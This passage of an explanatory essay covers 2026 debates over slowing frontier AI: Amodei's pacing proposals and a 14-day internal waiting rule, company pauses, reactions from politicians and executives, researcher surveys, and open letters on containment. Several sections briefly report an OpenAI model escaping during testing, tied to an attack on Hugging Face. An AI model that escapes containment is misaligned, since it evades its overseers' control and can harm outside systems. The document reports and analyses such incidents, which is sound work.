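3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that both can verify.

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so on his view many people could die because of a delay. In the example above, a two-year delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from 10% to below about 8.6%.

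He wants to slow down without losing the American lead, and supports restricting China's access to chips. This makes the third step harder, because China would have to accept limits from countries that are also trying to keep it behind. China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

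### What companies and politicians did

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow down. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, but Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent a model from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's did.

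The Standard reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as "hoaxes". He said elsewhere that "whoever wins AI wins", but a country could win the race and then lose control of its AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the warnings irresponsible and suggested they were part of a coordinated campaign. Huang advises Trump informally, and his company sells most of the chips that a slowdown would affect. Amodei had a commercial interest too, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and benefits from a reputation for care. Their motives don't settle whether AI is dangerous. Sanders, by contrast, objected that voluntary standards weren't enough and called for binding international rules.

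Some companies slowed down. OpenAI paused model training in the summer because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and paused training of its most capable models again in September. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It said no particular incident had caused the delay.

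These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without a treaty, but they are weaker evidence that it could stop for a year. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's restraint didn't slow the whole industry. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

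*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it develops its models further. The law would also limit how quickly AI can help build its successors. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

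Anthropic already follows a mild version of this limit. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

If a company finished such a model every four months, the 14-day rule would keep its best model out of this research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day rule about 75%. The company could still use its older models, so progress would slow by less than these percentages. But the rule is easier to apply than a general promise to be careful, because an embedded evaluator can check when a company starts to use a model.

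Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticised the proposal, arguing that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who could stop AI, and that rules for frontier laboratories would help the biggest companies shut out newcomers. Casar said slowing down was not enough and again called for a ban.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that staying in front also encourages competitors to race to superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field and that his strategy works to some extent from second place. That weakens his case for staying in front, though a company that fell far behind would probably have less influence.

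By early December, Congress had not passed Amodei's speed limit or Casar and Sanders's ban. Anthropic says it will postpone training again if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

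## How AI researchers have responded

Thousands of AI researchers have given their views on AGI by answering surveys, signing letters and sometimes leaving their jobs, although executives and politicians have done most of the public arguing.

### AAAI's questions about AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, a panel of 24 researchers prepared a report for the society on the future of the field. The panel also surveyed the society's wider community and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About two thirds of the responses came from people in universities, 53% from North America, and roughly a fifth from students.

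When respondents were asked what the field should put first, 77% chose designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The result mainly shows that most respondents don't think AGI should come before everything else. It is weak evidence that they reject AGI, because hardly anyone favours unacceptable risks, and somebody could choose the first answer and still hope to build an AGI that met the condition.

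The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports three more answers:

- 82% want public control of any AGI that private companies develop.
- 70% oppose halting research until safety mechanisms are in place.
- 76% think that scaling up current methods is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

"Public control" could mean government ownership, a strict regulator or an international body, so supporters of very different proposals can cite the 82%. The 70% also combines different opinions, since it includes people who didn't support a halt and people who thought nobody could enforce one, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). Those who thought a halt was unenforceable might support one if governments found a way to enforce it.

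If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% of them want public control and oppose a halt. LAION took a similar position in its petition, asking for a public research centre and rejecting a slowdown.

The answers about scaling are the most likely to be out of date, because respondents gave them before GPT-5 came out. It is also unclear how many people answered the AGI questions, since respondents chose their topics. About 55% chose reasoning, but only 31%, or about 147 people, chose embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot). The AGI percentages may therefore come from far fewer than all 475 respondents, probably those most interested in the subject.

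### Chances of catastrophe and everyday worries

AI Impacts, a research group focused on the long-term risks of AI, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes this latest survey, for which AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

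The researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the forecast was 2098. The gap is strange because a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't fully understand it, but thinks the different definitions and framing explain part of it. A government that relied on the 2042 forecast would expect AGI before the 2045 deadline in MacAskill's draft treaty, while one that relied on the 2098 forecast would expect it about half a century after that deadline.

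AI Impacts also asked how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. A very small change in opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and only 51% of respondents, across three versions of the question, gave at least 10%.

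The same thing probably happened in 2022, when two versions of the question produced an illogical result. Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that human failure to control AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, but only 5% that AI would cause it for any reason. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, suggested that this might just be because different people answered each version and the median was close to the divide between the two figures.

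In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive. 7.6% responded, and the researchers analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

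Karanam, one of the UCL team, titled an article about the survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, which overstates the result. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because it is happening now. The 3.4% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) were separate categories. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 12%, because one answer could count in several categories, so few researchers put the dangers of very advanced AI first even on the broader count.

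O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast, as if working on AI gave them special knowledge of the future. They also say that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. This is reasonable, since even Hinton, who thinks a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But asking for a single worry also hides how seriously people take their other worries. The two surveys are fairly consistent if many researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few spend most of their time worrying about it.

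### Who should build AI, and how openly

The UCL survey also covered some of the questions on which AGI proposals differ. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The team left "open source" undefined because people disagree about its meaning, so the result doesn't show whether researchers want companies to publish code, weights or training data.

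About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. People who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). This may be because people who expect AGI take both its benefits and its dangers more seriously, but the survey can't show whether the belief causes the other opinions.

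Two thirds of the AI researchers surveyed thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for what the systems do. But according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), researchers want the public to have a say "downstream", once the technology is on its way into use, and not "upstream", when researchers decide what to work on. They may therefore not welcome proposals from critics such as Blili-Hamelin, who want the public to help decide whether anyone should pursue AGI.

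In a 2019 survey, 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences reported a high level of trust in international organisations. This offers some encouragement to people who want an international AGI project. But researchers who trust an international organisation may not want it to build AGI, and most would probably first want to know who ran it.

### Opinion in autumn 2026

Most of these answers came before AI companies reported that their systems were doing a large part of the companies' research. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems.

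In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll in which 40% favoured slowing it, since adding those who wanted to stop could easily bring the total above half. If so, the reported majority depends on counting the two groups together.

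The Cybernews result is compatible with AAAI's, where 70% opposed a halt, because many people who reject a halt might accept a slower pace. Researchers already disagreed in AI Impacts' 2023 survey about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The Cybernews poll is therefore weak evidence that opinion has changed.

Cybernews's respondents disagreed about how close AGI is. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Under this definition, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. But 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. Respondents to AAAI's question about scaling were more sceptical, though scaling is only one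 part of current methods.

Thirty percent of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. Many researchers evidently hope for a good outcome and also want protection against a terrible one.

With only 103 people, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

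### Who answers the surveys

| Survey | When people answered | Answers analysed | Main groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, by O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 (7.6% responded) | 77% from universities and research organisations |
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 475 | 67% from universities, 53% from North America |
| AI Impacts, as described by Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 (10% responded) | Authors at six leading journals and conferences |
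| Cybernews, as described by Playtech | October 2026 | 103 | Authors of AI papers |

People at the frontier companies are the hardest for surveys to reach. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few of them, because their employers now publish less in the venues it uses to find participants. Surveys can therefore miss the people who would have to take part in a joint project or stop work under a ban.

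Industry researchers may hold different opinions from other AI researchers. In the UCL survey, they were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. On other subjects, answers varied little by employer. For example, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics thought companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images.

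O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and the rest. But their survey was only in English, and only 8% of respondents who named a country worked in China, so it can't show whether Chinese researchers would support an international project.

Low response rates cause a bigger problem. Suppose half of the 10% who answered AI Impacts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, about 5% of all those invited hold that view. If they would all have said 10% or more, about 95% do. Neither extreme is likely, but collecting more answers at the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range.

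In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote to 92 leading experts on AGI safety and governance, and 55% replied. GovAI's *New Survey* reports a broad consensus among respondents in favour of many safety practices. But GovAI chose which experts to contact, so the consensus may not extend to researchers who work on other topics.

Surveys are more useful for tracking changes over time, provided that the organisers ask similar people the same question. AI Impacts does this fairly well. In 2023 it expanded its survey from two conferences to six journals and conferences, and researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to the others. The wider sample therefore probably doesn't explain why the forecast for AI moved 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023.

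### The Manhattan Declaration

Scientists have also made collective appeals. On 26 September 2024, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* at the United Nations in New York. Bengio sponsored it with Alondra Nelson, a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study.

The ten points include international cooperation on research, especially on safety, and participation by researchers from around the world. The signatories promise open science and transparent research, particularly in work that matters to global AI governance and safety. They want AI to be a "global public good", and prefer safety and social benefit to "rapid advancement at any cost". This last preference, like AAAI's reference to "acceptable" risks, is easy to agree with.

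The declaration sets out principles but does not establish a laboratory, provide a budget or limit training. Its signatories included James Manyika of Google, Rossi of IBM and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as well as the heads of research and campaigning organisations. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* contrasts it with earlier agreements that governments and companies had also joined. The company researchers signed as individuals, so Manyika's signature did not oblige Google to publish more of its work.

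### The letter on containment

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an appeal for an international body that would keep a registry of security incidents and set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks. They asked developers to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body.

In BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said the group wrote the letter after talking to people who work on AI and on computer security. They were worried about models escaping during tests, as OpenAI's had done before the attack on Hugging Face.

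Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, compares the proposed body to independent air accident investigators, whose reports help the whole industry learn from a crash. He thinks that the incidents so far have been fairly minor and that cutting the test environment off from the internet could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*.

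Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk. That argument doesn't by itself explain why he didn't sign, because the signatories partly agree with it. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun may also object to a new international body, or not want to be associated with the other signatories.

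The letter also doesn't show what its signatories think about AGI. They didn't ask for a pause or a joint project, and a scientist who wanted AGI as soon as possible could sign it because escaped models are bad for everyone.

### What signature counts leave out

An open letter lists the people who signed it, but not those who refused or never saw it. The UCL team found 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted over about four years. Four hundred signatures are equal to about a quarter of 1% of that number, but this doesn't mean that the others disagree.

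The number of signatures also depends on whom the organisers know. Nearly 70 of the October signatories, about one in six, were Canadian. This probably reflects Lie, Hinton and Bengio's contacts in Canada more than unusually strong Canadian opinions about containment. The count also changes over time. UA.News reported 350 signatories from 31 countries.

Signature counts from different letters can't be added together because many people, including Hinton and Bengio, have signed several. Signing is also public, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes an online debate that has become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Some researchers may stay silent to avoid being labelled, and others may sign because their friends have. Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure but have low response rates.

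A letter can be good evidence that well-informed people support a particular request. The July letter on pacing AI research was interesting mainly because its signatories worked at the companies it would affect.

### Leaving, staying and working elsewhere

Leaving a job is harder than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of how strongly somebody holds a view. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

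His resignation is evidence that he was sincere, and he worked at both of the companies he describes. Neither fact shows how many of his former colleagues agree with him. Most of them stayed, but they may have done so for the pay, because they think the danger is small, or because they think they can reduce it from inside.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, encourages people to be suspicious of what she says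 because the laboratory pays her.

Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. But the interviews show that an employee can fear extinction and stay in the job, so counting resignations would underestimate how many people are worried.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that each could simply stop. The signatories of the July letter had said that no company could slow the research alone. Both claims may be right, because one company could stop its own work without slowing the others much.

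Some well-known signatories have changed their own work. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, as Jackson (2025) notes in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, although other signatories of that appeal still worked at AI companies. Bengio, who already worked at a university and so didn't have to leave a frontier company, founded LawZero in 2025, a non-profit trying to design AI that is safe because it doesn't pursue goals of its own.

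Nobody seems to have counted the signatories who have moved to public or non-profit projects. A low number wouldn't prove that the rest were insincere, because someone who leaves a frontier company usually loses access to its models and computing power. LAION, the Centre for Future Generations and the bridge-power blueprint propose large public centres that might let researchers keep working at that scale, but none of the centres is hiring yet.
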